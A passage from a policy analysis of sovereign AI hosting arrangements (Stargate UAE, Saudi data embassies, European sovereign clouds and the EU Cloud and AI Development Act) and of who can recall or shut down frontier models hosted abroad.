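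The OpenAI for Countries label now covers very different deals. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 18 initiatives by June 2026. About half involved Stargate, and six were only about education. Iceland offered language data in exchange for access rather than paying for a data center. OpenAI has stepped back from some large projects, including ones in Britain and Norway, so an announcement is weak evidence that a data center will follow.

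OpenAI does not offer partners ownership of its models. It argues that independence in models is out of reach for most countries, which should aim for well-adapted access instead. *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities* (Schwartz, 2025) quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, as telling a conference in Malaysia, "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering." The article also quotes Kiril Evtimov, technology chief of the Emirati AI company G42, as saying, "Technically, this is probably as sovereign as it will get." Evtimov suggested that countries could use open-source models for some purposes, such as government services, which amounts to conceding that being able to adapt a model is of limited use if the supplier can withdraw it.

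OpenAI advertises the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI", yet its first Stargate partner abroad was the UAE, which the monitoring group Freedom House rates "not free". According to Meinhardt and colleagues, OpenAI responds that working with such governments can make them more liberal. Partnering with the UAE gives OpenAI a reason to keep control of the weights, because it can watch for abuse only while it runs the service.

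### The security paper

Within two weeks of the launch, OpenAI added a short paper, *Our Approach to Security*, in which it promises continuous oversight of everyone with access to its information systems, intellectual property and models. It adds that "No individual or entity will gain such access without our direct approval."

The promise must concern the systems underneath ChatGPT, presumably including the weights, because OpenAI does not approve ChatGPT users one by one. The promise makes no exception for a host government or for the local company that owns the building, so OpenAI's stated policy gives Emirati officials no special right to the weights.

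OpenAI's second commitment is to evaluate the risks before each deployment of a new model. It expects that some advanced models will pose risks that are "incompatible with certain deployment environments", judged under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to rate dangerous capabilities. A partner state can therefore pay for a data center that OpenAI then considers unsuitable for its newest model. The company also works with the American officials who oversee export controls, so the decision may not be OpenAI's alone. The paper opens with three principles, one of which is to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America.

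These terms make sense for safety, because declining to send a model to a poorly protected site is much easier than getting it back later. But the review comes before deployment, and OpenAI does not explain what would happen if a model already running in Abu Dhabi turned out to be dangerous, including who would shut it down and how much warning the host would get. OpenAI mentions hardware-backed security and "strong cryptographic safeguards" but does not promise to encrypt the weights at every site or to keep the keys in the United States. The paper is also a policy statement, which the company can rewrite. Unpublished contracts with the UAE may settle some of these points.

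### Who builds and runs Stargate UAE

The UAE–US AI Campus is a planned group of data centers near Abu Dhabi with a capacity of up to 5 gigawatts. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster, which needs roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

G42 is building the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to the official Emirati announcement, *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025). Cisco is supplying networking and security, and Nvidia and SoftBank are also partners. The Decoder reports that G42 is paying for the cluster, so G42 probably owns the buildings, but the announcements do not specify who owns the chips inside them. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42.

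Stargate UAE is in-country hosting because American companies will operate it. If G42 ran the models on OpenAI's behalf, it would be a partner-operated cloud. The distinction is less clear in practice because OpenAI depends on a local company to build the site and on state utilities to power it.

The United States attached political conditions. In return for Nvidia chips and other technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* calls the arrangement "dual investments" and stresses that the partners developed it in close coordination with Washington. The UAE can receive advanced American chips without individual licences only until about April 2027, according to The National's *UAE's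 AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). Chips already installed would keep working after that, but the UAE needs new ones to fill the rest of the campus.

It is hard to establish how much of this was running by late 2026. The partners had promised the first 200 megawatts, a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4 per cent of the campus, for that year. In May the UAE's ambassador in Washington said that the first chips had arrived and that this capacity would be online "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). In August an executive at Khazna, the company building the data centers, said that two 100-megawatt buildings were enclosed and that Khazna would hand over capacity to customers before the end of the year, according to an interview in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional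 conflict* (2026).

tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*, also from August, went further and reported that Stargate UAE was starting to come online in phases, citing a newsletter. But in late October The National still considered it unclear how far the first phase had got, and described everything beyond it as existing only on paper. None of these accounts gives a figure for capacity in operation. The safest reading is that the builders had finished much of the first 200 megawatts and that OpenAI may have been using some of it.

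### Where the weights are

OpenAI does not state in its security paper or its Stargate announcement where it stores the weights of the models that serve the UAE or who holds the keys. A separate product, "inference residency", gives part of the answer. With it, OpenAI promises eligible business and university customers that it will run the model on chips inside the UAE to answer their requests. This goes further than OpenAI's data residency, which covers only storage.

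Chips need a model's weights in memory to compute an answer, so working copies of some OpenAI models must be in the UAE while the service runs. OpenAI has not announced this. It is an inference from how such models work, but it is hard to see how else the company could keep its promise. Having copies in the country does not necessarily let anyone there use the weights without OpenAI. The company could store them locally in encrypted form, or load them from abroad whenever it starts a machine, and in both cases release the key only to hardware it trusts.

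It is also unclear whose machines these are. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI offers UAE data residency for enterprise customers* reported that customers' stored data would sit in Microsoft's data centers in the UAE, and that OpenAI might later use its own infrastructure. OpenAI was already listing inference residency there in early June 2026, when Khazna had not yet handed over its first capacity, so the service probably began on someone else's hardware, perhaps Microsoft's. If so, OpenAI put a model in the UAE before its flagship site there was ready, and what happens to Stargate does not reliably show whether weights are in the country.

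OpenAI's help page for the service, *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, also suggests how the company could cut it off. In the November version, OpenAI promises to keep only the AI chips' processing of customers' content inside the region. It may check accounts, route requests and run analytics elsewhere. If OpenAI does check accounts abroad, it can refuse an Emirati ministry's request before the request reaches any machine in Abu Dhabi. That would let it end the service from California without touching the local copy of the model, which would sit unused until someone deleted it.

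Customers who buy ChatGPT Enterprise through Amazon's online marketplace can store their data in the UAE, but OpenAI offers them inference residency only in the United States.

### A local version that lags

In August, tbreak reported that the UAE option offered only GPT-5.2 and excluded the newer GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI's help page confirms that this was true at the time and shows that it changed within months.

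| Version of the help page | Models listed for ChatGPT with UAE inference residency |
|---|---|
| 6 June 2026 | GPT-5.2 only |
| 31 August 2026 | GPT-5.2 only |
| 30 October 2026 | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna |
| 26 November 2026 | The GPT-5.6 family |

OpenAI said in June, and again in August, that the limit to GPT-5.2 also applied to developers who use its models through their own software. It had dropped GPT-5.2 from the list by the end of October, about four months after it first gave the GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. The November list includes more of the GPT-5.6 models but none from the newer GPT-6 generation. The UAE version of ChatGPT still lacks several features, including shared workspace agents.

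The company gives no reason for the lag. OpenAI may have been following the security paper and holding back models until it had reviewed the site. A shortage of local chips, slow demand or a wait for American approval could explain the lag equally well. OpenAI has no such list of restricted models for its European or American regions, so the cause is probably specific to the UAE.

If OpenAI had discovered a serious fault in GPT-5.2 that summer, it could have shut the model down, but these customers would have had no local model. It could have sent their requests to a newer model abroad, but that would have broken the promise that some of them had bought the service for, and a hospital or ministry subject to data-localization rules might have been unable to agree. Or it could have kept the faulty model running behind extra filters while it prepared a replacement. Anthropic had an easier choice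 in June 2026 because everyone who lost Fable 5 could still use its older models. With only one local model, OpenAI would have been under pressure to keep it running even if the fault warranted shutting it down.

Extra filters might have taken time too. If they were classifiers like the ones on Fable 5, and OpenAI applied its inference promise to them, OpenAI would have had to install each new classifier on chips in the UAE before that classifier could protect anyone there.

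The lag also meant that a fault in GPT-5.6 that came to light in July could not have harmed users of the UAE version, who didn't have that model. Customers elsewhere were in effect testing it for them. A government that values reliability over having the latest model might reasonably ask for such a delay, provided security fixes were not delayed too.

By late November the UAE version had improved by offering several models, but OpenAI listed only the GPT-5.6 family, and GPT-5.5 was gone from the page. Its removal may be a step back, because models from one family often share training data and methods and so may share faults. OpenAI may well keep an older model ready in the UAE without advertising it. If it does not, a problem common to the whole family would leave it facing the same choice as in the summer.

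OpenAI twice replaced the line-up of models running in the UAE between the end of August and late November, which shows that it kept the power to change them. A state with its own copy of the weights could have refused the new versions or kept GPT-5.2.

### What the host can do without the keys

The UAE has many ways to hurt OpenAI. It controls the land, and its state companies control the electricity. The National calculates that the first gigawatt at full load would use almost three times as much power as all the country's data centers do today, and that the full campus would raise national electricity consumption by a quarter. State-backed bodies plan the power stations, the grid and much of the demand together, and two of them are building a 1-gigawatt gas plant to supply data centers. Like any state, the UAE also decides who may build on its territory and which foreign engineers may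 live there.

All of these powers let a government stop a model. They are useful to a government that wants to shut down a foreign system it considers dangerous, or threaten to, but they do very little for one that fears someone else will stop the model. For example, the UAE can turn off the electricity if OpenAI misbehaves, but that doesn't let it force OpenAI's servers to accept a request.

Seizing the machines would not obviously give the UAE the model weights. If OpenAI holds the encryption keys, the weights on the disks are unreadable, and those in the chips' memory disappear when the power goes off. Officials with unlimited physical access could try to extract the weights from a running machine, which is presumably why OpenAI's planning covers insider threats and physical security. There is no public sign that anyone in the UAE has tried. A seizure would more likely yield the chips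 themselves, which could run an open-weight model, as Evtimov suggested for some government work, but the UAE would then have trouble buying more chips.

The UAE also has a subtler kind of influence through its money. On 2 November 2026 the state oil company ADNOC announced a multi-year partnership with OpenAI and G42, under which OpenAI's technology will help plan oil production, logistics and sales. OpenAI signed further agreements with Abu Dhabi's government and investment funds at about the same time. Funds in the region are reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). A company raising that much money will be reluctant to cut off a country that supplies some of it.

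But this influence is over OpenAI, and the June order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic disagreed with that order but complied the same evening, whatever its customers and investors thought. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the producing state can withdraw access in days "without regard to alliances". The UAE would have to persuade officials in Washington, where it has some influence. It hosts American troops and has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. But in a serious dispute, Washington could freeze the money the UAE has already invested there.

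The UAE has deliberately reduced its options by agreeing to cut AI ties with China. "We are not hedging," its ambassador said in May. "We are not diversifying away." That commitment presumably helped it win the chips. It also weakened the country's bargaining power, because a threat to switch suppliers would now be less convincing, at least until a developer outside the United States and China can offer something comparable.

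The same influence could interfere with a recall that OpenAI wanted. If OpenAI found a dangerous fault in a model that ADNOC used every day, it would have to withdraw the model from a major customer and possibly from a shareholder. A substitute would help, and ADNOC has at least the beginnings of one. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes ENERGYai, a system ADNOC developed with the firm AIQ around a 70-billion-parameter model. The article does not explain whether ENERGYai could take over the new work. ADNOC says that its own experts will keep control of key decisions, which should also make it easier to cope if OpenAI's model is suddenly withdrawn.

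Emirati officials have begun to pay attention to foreign suppliers' remote access to data centers. In November Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the government's head of cyber security, called for operators to secure data centers "as sovereign assets from the first design drawing" and to extend that protection to every vendor with remote access, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). This is ordinary good practice against hackers, but the connection a hacker might exploit may also be the one OpenAI uses to update or stop a model. A state that supervised that connection closely could delay an unwelcome command, even if it couldn't keep the model running for long without OpenAI's cooperation.

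### Data centers in a war

Iranian attacks damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in March 2026, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. After the war began in February, Iran fired missiles and drones at neighbouring states that host American forces. Amazon said drones had directly struck the two UAE sites, damaging the structures and disrupting their power. Its cloud services in the region were still not back to normal in September, according to The Straits Times.

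Stargate UAE has so far been threatened but not attacked. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named it as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location, captioned with a boast that Iran could see everything. Two sources confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked. In October a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned that data centers and AI facilities in the region could become targets if fighting resumed.

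The UAE is quietly redesigning the campus in response. Six people told Reuters about the revision, and four of them said a network of data centers around the country will probably replace the single site. Officials are also considering air defences, underground construction, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it keeps the details under review. The first phase will probably stay where it is, with some added protection.

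If a missile hits a data center, the host country loses its local service, possibly for months, though OpenAI still has other copies of the model. In-country hosting protects against a cut cable or a crisis abroad, but in a regional war the local installation may be the first thing to fail. A backup in a friendly country would be safer from missiles but more exposed to foreign law.

An attack would also complicate a recall. If a strike destroyed half a building and emergency crews carried out the surviving equipment, OpenAI might have no reliable record of where every disk went. Encryption would make this much less serious, provided the keys were elsewhere and nobody had left a decrypted copy behind. Without encryption, the company would have to search the rubble for its weights.

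Dispersing the campus makes it harder to destroy but gives OpenAI more to keep track of. Every site that runs a model needs guards, trusted staff, access to the weights and a way to receive keys. After a recall, somebody has to confirm that each site has complied, including any inside a mountain that the military controls. OpenAI could limit the problem by running its best models at only one or two sites, but this would give up much of the protection that dispersal was meant to provide.

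War also gives a host government reason to want an installation that can run alone, with its keys inside the country. If it expects an enemy to cut its undersea cables, it has good reason not to run hospitals and air defence on a service that checks accounts in another country. A government could ask for such an installation without meaning to defy Washington, but the developer would still lose its ability to shut the model off remotely. OpenAI could refuse on the grounds in its security paper, since a site within range of Iranian missiles is a plausible example of an unsuitable environment for an advanced model.

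### Saudi Arabia: HUMAIN and data embassies

Saudi Arabia has partnered with a wider range of companies. In May 2025 it launched HUMAIN, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. HUMAIN has made agreements with American chip designers and Amazon's cloud business. In November 2025 it announced a plan with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to build a data center of about 500 megawatts in Saudi Arabia and deploy xAI's Grok models across the country.

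The promise to deploy Grok nationwide leaves open who would hold its weights. If xAI runs the models itself, HUMAIN would be in much the same position as G42, owning a valuable data center but not controlling the weights. If HUMAIN runs them, the arrangement would be closer to a partner-operated cloud, and recalling the weights would require HUMAIN's help. HUMAIN can also fall back on ALLaM, its own family of Arabic models, and on some older Grok versions whose weights xAI has published. Neither would match a current frontier model, but HUMAIN could keep using both even if the Commerce Department cut off its access to newer Grok models.

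In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for public comment. It would allow "data embassies", data centers on Saudi soil to which another country's law applies. The model is Estonia, which keeps backup copies of its government records in Luxembourg under a treaty that bars Luxembourg's authorities from entering the premises without permission.

The Saudi draft describes three kinds of hub. A private hub would serve a foreign government alone, under that government's law. An extended hub would let a company run a data center under the law of a foreign state that has an agreement with Saudi Arabia. In a virtual hub, a cloud provider would serve ordinary customers, and the law of an approved foreign state would apply to the content they store there. Consultation closed in May 2025. A Saudi law needs a royal decree to take effect, and a final version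 could differ from the draft, so the scheme is best treated as a proposal.

The draft seems meant to protect customers' data rather than model weights. Weights are also files, so a developer that stored them with a Saudi cloud company could plausibly claim them as protected customer content. The claim would be weaker if the developer ran the data center itself, because it would then be the provider and its users the customers. A private hub would raise the fewest doubts, since the guest government's law would cover everything inside it, but few developers would want to operate as part of a foreign embassy.

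If the law did cover weights, it would mainly protect their owner against the Saudi state. A Saudi ministry that tried to seize Grok would be defying foreign law and breaking the kingdom's own promise. If that foreign law were American, a Commerce Department order to stop serving Saudi users would apply to the site with less dispute than before, and the Saudi authorities would have agreed in advance not to interfere. Such a data embassy would make it easier to recall a model. It might persuade a nervous developer to send its best model to Riyadh, but in exchange Saudi Arabia would give up some of the legal control that governments usually want from sovereign AI.

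A third country might benefit more. A small European or African state could keep its records, and perhaps an open-weight model, in a private hub under its own law and with cheap Saudi energy. But it would depend on Saudi Arabia to honour the agreement and keep the power on, and the agreement would not protect the hub from Iranian drone attacks.

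## European sovereign clouds and Stargate UK

European governments have mostly sought control by changing who operates the cloud. According to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), three foreign companies hold more than 70 per cent of the European cloud market, and European providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022. Building replacements would take years, so France and Germany have local companies running American software instead. Those companies can refuse an instruction from the American supplier, which nobody in Abu Dhabi can do for Stargate UAE. But that power is useful only if the operator's machines hold a frontier model, and there is little public evidence so far that they do.

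### Who runs the software

S3NS, the Thales company that runs Google's technology in France, offers the best documented of these clouds. Its main product, PREMI3NS, uses machines and a network separate from Google's public cloud, and only S3NS operates it. In December 2025, PREMI3NS obtained SecNumCloud, the French cybersecurity agency's qualification for clouds that handle sensitive data. Patience (2026), in *S3NS & Sovereignty*, counts 276 requirements for the qualification, including protection against foreign laws that apply across borders.

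The qualification also caps non-EU companies' holdings at 24 per cent of the shares or votes individually and 39 per cent collectively, according to Forrester's *S3NS Summit Highlights Sovereignty And Trusted Cloud Progress*. Patience puts Google's stake at about 20 per cent. In May 2026 a Google representative told a French parliamentary inquiry under oath that the company has only an observer's seat at S3NS, with no vote or veto (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026).

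Google writes the software, and S3NS decides when to install it. Under the original plan described by Le Monde (2022), S3NS staff would run security tests on every update before installing it. Google's engineers could help with serious problems, but only under Thales escort and video surveillance. Today, Google delivers a new service, S3NS trains its staff and assesses the security, the French agency qualifies the service, and customers then get access. This process used to take about six months, and S3NS now expects it to take about one. An urgent patch may well move faster, but if Google found a fault in a model running on S3NS's cloud, the fix would still have to wait for S3NS's tests.

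For now the delay is hypothetical, because Gemini, Google's best model, isn't available on PREMI3NS. In March 2026 customers could rent Nvidia H100 chips there and run models on them. S3NS planned to add Google's AI platform in the second half of the year, initially with open models only. Gemini, which is closed, was to follow at an unspecified later date. The chips come in groups of eight with about 640 gigabytes of memory in total, so a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would need two groups. A French ministry with enough money could therefore run a large open-weight model that Google couldn't switch off, but it couldn't run Gemini.

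If Gemini does arrive, who can recall it will depend on how it is deployed. S3NS might forward requests to Google's own data centers. Google could then end the service as quickly as Anthropic did in June, and customers would lose much of the separation they pay for. Or Google might install the weights on S3NS machines. It would then need S3NS's cooperation to remove them, unless it had kept the decryption key or built in a licence that expires.

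Microsoft's partners are Bleu in France, owned by Orange and Capgemini, and Delos in Germany, a subsidiary of the software company SAP. Delos serves the German public sector from German data centers with German staff. Corine de Bilbao, the head of Microsoft France, told the same inquiry that Microsoft has no shares in Bleu and no operational control over it, and that Bleu's services are physically disconnected from Microsoft's public cloud. If so, Bleu's own staff, rather than Microsoft, would have to install new versions or switch off a model.

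It is harder to establish which models these two clouds offer. Microsoft's catalogue lists more than 11,000, including some from OpenAI and Mistral. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel (2026), two Microsoft executives, write in their progress report *One year on* that customers can deploy the same catalogue on "sovereignty‑aligned infrastructure". They do not specify whether that includes Bleu and Delos, or whether OpenAI's newest models are available there. A ministry shouldn't assume that either cloud has the model it wants, since even a nearly complete catalogue could lack it.

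Amazon has no partner of this kind. It owns the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which is physically and logically separate from the rest of its network. EU residents run it, and Amazon intends to staff it with EU citizens in future. Meinhardt and colleagues do not name any models on it. Amazon's employees in Europe would install and remove any models it offers. They might hesitate over an American order that conflicted with German law, but they work for the company that received it. At S3NS or Bleu, a company that the US government has no direct authority over would decide whether to carry out such an order.

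### OpenAI for Germany and Stargate UK

OpenAI for Germany is the clearest attempt to put a closed frontier model on a partner-operated cloud. SAP and OpenAI announced the service for German public employees in September 2025 and planned to launch it in 2026. Delos would run it on Microsoft's Azure technology, and SAP planned to expand Delos to 4,000 AI chips. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel discussed Delos in April 2026 without mentioning the service, which is weak evidence that it had not yet started.

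A recall there would involve more companies than Anthropic's did in June. OpenAI would decide to withdraw the model, Delos would presumably have to unload it, and both would depend on Microsoft's software. OpenAI could avoid relying on the other companies by encrypting the weights and keeping the key, and its security paper suggests it would want some control of this kind. Delos could then protect a ministry's files from an American court but could not keep the model running against OpenAI's wishes. SAP and OpenAI stressed data sovereignty and German legal standards when they announced the project, and a service can meet both even if the developer can still withdraw the model.

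OpenAI promised Britain something closer to the Gulf arrangement. *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) announced a partnership with Nvidia and Nscale, a British data-center company, to run OpenAI's models on British computers for "specialist use cases where jurisdiction matters", such as public services, finance, research and national security. OpenAI would "explore" taking up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, with the potential for 31,000 later, at several sites including Cobalt Park in north-east England.

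A British court could have ordered Nscale to preserve records because the machines would have been under British jurisdiction. But OpenAI's announcement did not offer the British government the weights or the keys, so Stargate UK would probably have been in-country hosting, with Nscale filling G42's role and OpenAI still subject to the Commerce Department.

OpenAI paused the project on 9 April 2026. The company told Bloomberg (*OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs*, 2026) that it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) attributes the regulatory problem to Britain's rules on AI and copyright and notes that OpenAI gave no timeline. Bloomberg also connects the pause to OpenAI's efforts to rein in spending before a stock-market listing, and Computer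 Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* suggests that wider uncertainties may have been behind it. These explanations are compatible. British electricity was already expensive when OpenAI announced the project, so the company's own finances had probably changed too. In July, Meinhardt and colleagues still described the project as shelved.

The pause meant that British agencies with work too sensitive for a foreign data center lost a local option before they had begun to use it, though ChatGPT remained available in Britain. OpenAI had promised only to explore renting the chips. A government that wants local capacity to survive a supplier's change of plan needs a contract for a minimum amount of it, or chips that can run another developer's models.

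### Microsoft's promise to keep services running

In April 2025, while the United States and the European Union were arguing about tariffs, Microsoft promised to challenge in court any government order to suspend its European cloud services. A year later, Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel reported that this promise was legally binding in contracts with European national governments and the European Commission.

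Microsoft also planned for losing in court. It would designate European partners to keep services running, store backup copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland, and give the partners the legal right to use that code if a court forced Microsoft to stop providing them. The Stack's *Rattled Microsoft promises EU cloud contingency plans* notes that Microsoft did not specify which code. The 2026 progress report covers a continuity partnership with Delos but does not mention the Swiss repository, so it is unclear whether Microsoft has set it up. The partnerships have progressed more visibly. TechRadar's *Microsoft and SAP sign deal to keep EU cloud running* reports that Microsoft, Delos and Bleu have formed a group to maintain service in a crisis.

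These promises would have done little against an order like the one in June. Microsoft could sue, but it would still have to comply during the case unless a judge suspended the order. Lutnick's letter also named two models and did not cover cloud operations, so Microsoft could reasonably have concluded that its promise did not apply. The letter went to Anthropic, which had made no such promise. The source code stored in Switzerland would not have replaced the missing model. A partner with Azure's source code could perhaps keep email and databases running, but a frontier model's weights are separate and often belong to another company. Microsoft's commitments do not mention depositing weights.

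The promise to contest orders also has no exception for safety. The US government might, for example, show Microsoft convincing evidence that a model on its European servers was helping people attack power grids, and order it to shut down the service running the model. If that counted as suspending cloud operations, Microsoft would have a contractual duty to fight an order it agreed with. The promise covers orders from any government, including Germany's, although Microsoft also promises to respect European law. It doesn't prevent Microsoft or OpenAI from withdrawing a model on their own initiative, so as written it would obstruct few recalls.

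The backup arrangements are meant to keep a service running after Microsoft has stopped it, and they would work just as well if Microsoft had stopped it for a good reason. As a routine safeguard, Microsoft also now has people living in Europe approve and monitor its engineers' remote access to systems that hold European customers' data, so an emergency change from the United States may have to wait for their approval.

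After June 2026, European buyers have reason to ask for something stronger, such as a promise never to cut off a model. Without exceptions, that promise would require the supplier to leave a dangerous model running. But an exception for anything the supplier calls a safety problem would make the promise worthless, because officials defended the June order on safety grounds. A workable exception might let the supplier withdraw one version of a model immediately, provided that it showed its evidence to a European authority within days and kept an older version available in the meantime. If the evidence was poor, the authority could order the supplier to restore the withdrawn version.

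### The Commission's four levels

The Cloud and AI Development Act would write some of these demands into law. The European Commission proposed it on 3 June 2026, nine days before Anthropic's models became unavailable. It would sort clouds for the public sector into four "Union assurance levels". Nearly every provider would have to reach level 1, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), and member states would assess which activities in sectors such as energy, health care and defence need a higher level. A public body that had to change clouds would get 12 months to move, if technically feasible, according to Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*.

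The table summarizes the main differences between the four levels, based on the criteria in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). All four require the provider to be established in the EU and to keep its infrastructure there, though a public body can waive the location rule at level 1.

| Level | Foreign control of the cloud company | Foreign software |
|---|---|---|
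| 1 | Allowed, if no foreign law or practice makes the company report software flaws before anyone has exploited them | No specific limits |
| 2 | Allowed, if the company can stop its foreign owner from cutting or degrading the service | Allowed with audits of security-relevant source code, a migration plan and blocks on disruptive remote features |
| 3 | Not allowed, unless the Commission has approved the owner's country | As at level 2 |
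| 4 | Not allowed | Allowed only if no foreign entity effectively controls its design, development, maintenance or evolution |

The AWS European Sovereign Cloud could not rise above level 2 unless the Commission approved the United States for level 3. One condition for approval is that the country cannot compel cloud companies to degrade or disrupt their services. The June order makes it hard to argue that the United States meets this condition, even though it targeted a model developer. S3NS has a better chance of reaching level 3 because Thales controls it, but it seems unable to reach level 4 while Google designs its software.

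Levels 2 and 3 could prevent the developer from recalling a model. The operator would have to block any remote feature in foreign software that could "materially tamper with or disrupt" a system, including during updates. A remote off-switch for a model is such a feature, and an expiring licence might be one too. The operator must also prevent both foreign firms and foreign governments from interrupting the service. The criteria contain no exception for a developer that has found a dangerous fault, so S3NS could lose its level by allowing Google to keep an emergency switch.

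The developer would also see less of how its model is used. From level 1 upwards, customer data must stay in the EU, and the Commission counts telemetry (automatic records of how people use the service) as customer data. The public body can agree to an exception at the first three levels. At level 4, the rule covers only data that a risk assessment has identified as sensitive, but allows no exceptions. From level 2, technical support must also take place within the EU. An American developer that wanted to watch for misuse would therefore need a safety team in Europe or an operator willing to monitor for it.

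The rule on software flaws could make American-controlled clouds fail even level 1, the lowest level. To get Fable 5 back, Anthropic promised to warn the US government quickly about serious jailbreaks. If Congress made such warnings a legal duty for cloud companies, American-controlled clouds might break the rule. That depends on whether a jailbreak counts as a software vulnerability, which is debatable.

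At the top level, a foreign developer would have to give up nearly everything it now controls. The Commission defines effective control to include influence over a component's technical evolution, its security fixes and its long-term continuity. OpenAI decides all of these for GPT, so a closed GPT model would fail even if a European company held a copy of the weights. An open-weight model is a harder case, because a European operator could maintain its own copy, but a strict auditor might object that a company in California or Hangzhou designed the original.

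All this assumes that a model counts as software. The proposal uses the definition in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, under which software consists of computer code. Weights are numbers, so a developer could plausibly argue that the rules cover only the programs that load and serve them. If auditors agreed, a level 4 cloud could host a foreign model trained in secret, as long as every program around it was under European control. Parliament and the Council should decide whether weights count as software before they adopt the criteria, because the answer determines whether the top level keeps foreign models out.

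They have time to do so, because the proposal is going through the ordinary legislative procedure, which gives Parliament and the Council of member states equal say, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) file. It was still a proposal in August, when Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) described it. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, expects the sovereignty levels to be one of the main political battles.

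### How European regulators could withdraw a model

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the Commission request that the developer of a general-purpose model restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The request is in effect binding, because a developer that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained these powers in August 2026. Before making a request, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the developer and accept binding commitments instead.

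Article 79 gives national authorities a second route. If an AI system presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules, they can order the companies that supply or use it to correct, withdraw or recall it, with a deadline of at most 15 working days. Neither route covers systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which are among the systems most likely to run on a sovereign cloud.

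If the Commission ordered Google to recall a version of Gemini that ran on S3NS machines, Google might be unable to comply alone because it could not access them. The Commission would then be threatening to fine Google for failing to do something that only S3NS could do. A French authority could order S3NS directly to recall the model if S3NS counted as a distributor or user of the system. S3NS says it would reject a demand from the US government, but as a French company it could not lawfully ignore the French authority.

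Recall can therefore remain possible on partner-operated clouds, but part of the power over it moves from Washington to European regulators, who have no obvious reason to cut off their own hospitals for leverage. This also fits the Commission's proposal, whose new criteria forbid disruption by foreign states and companies but not by European authorities. A developer that found a fault could take its evidence to the regulator, which would order the operator to act.

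This route is slow. Anthropic shut down its models in under five hours, whereas a European authority would have to receive the evidence, understand it and issue an order, and might allow the operator up to three weeks. The authority would also need its own experts. In November 2026 the analyst firm Futurum reported that the EU had selected a consortium led by Capgemini to assess the cyber risks of advanced models. Capgemini co-owns Bleu, so it may also profit from hosting the models it helps to assess.

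### "Sovereignty washing"

Critics call much of this market "sovereignty washing", the selling of dependence as independence. Meinhardt and colleagues partly agree, having found that these products often rearrange dependence without ending it. They add that changing supplier does not remove exposure to American law, because the strongest rivals are also American.

The suppliers reply that no one can be completely independent. De Bilbao told the French inquiry that no state or company can master the whole AI supply chain alone, and that what matters is how the parties organize their dependence and what guarantees they give. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes of Google Cloud said that Google has dependencies too. He blamed "monoculture", in which older software companies use legal terms to lock customers in. Google has an interest in this argument, since it has less than 10 per cent of the French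 cloud market and would gain if customers could leave Microsoft more easily. S3NS points to the French agency's public defence of SecNumCloud as a demanding standard.

The suppliers have the better argument on data. S3NS is answerable only to European law, and its management says that Google has no technical means of reaching customers' data on its own. Its qualification took years to obtain and is more than a label. The suppliers are less convincing on continuity. S3NS could keep running its current version if Google stopped sending updates, but without security patches that version would become riskier every month.

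The criticism is strongest for frontier models, because a government can buy the most carefully separated cloud in Europe and still find that the closed model it wanted is unavailable there, or that the developer has kept the key. Meinhardt and colleagues suggest open-source AI as one way to give governments more choices. They also cite Stargate UK, which OpenAI shelved without any foreign government intervening, as an example of how exposed customers remain.

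## Disconnected government systems and remote off-switches

S3NS's French cloud still didn't offer Gemini in March 2026, although Google had been selling the model since August 2025 for servers with no outside connection. Requests on these servers never pass through the developer's data centers, so a shutdown like Anthropic's in June would not disable the model. The customer has this protection because a working copy of the closed model is in a building the developer doesn't control. To recall that copy against the customer's wishes, the developer needs a mechanism built in before delivery, most plausibly a licence that expires. However, a licence long enough to protect the customer also makes the recall slow.

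### What Google and Microsoft sell

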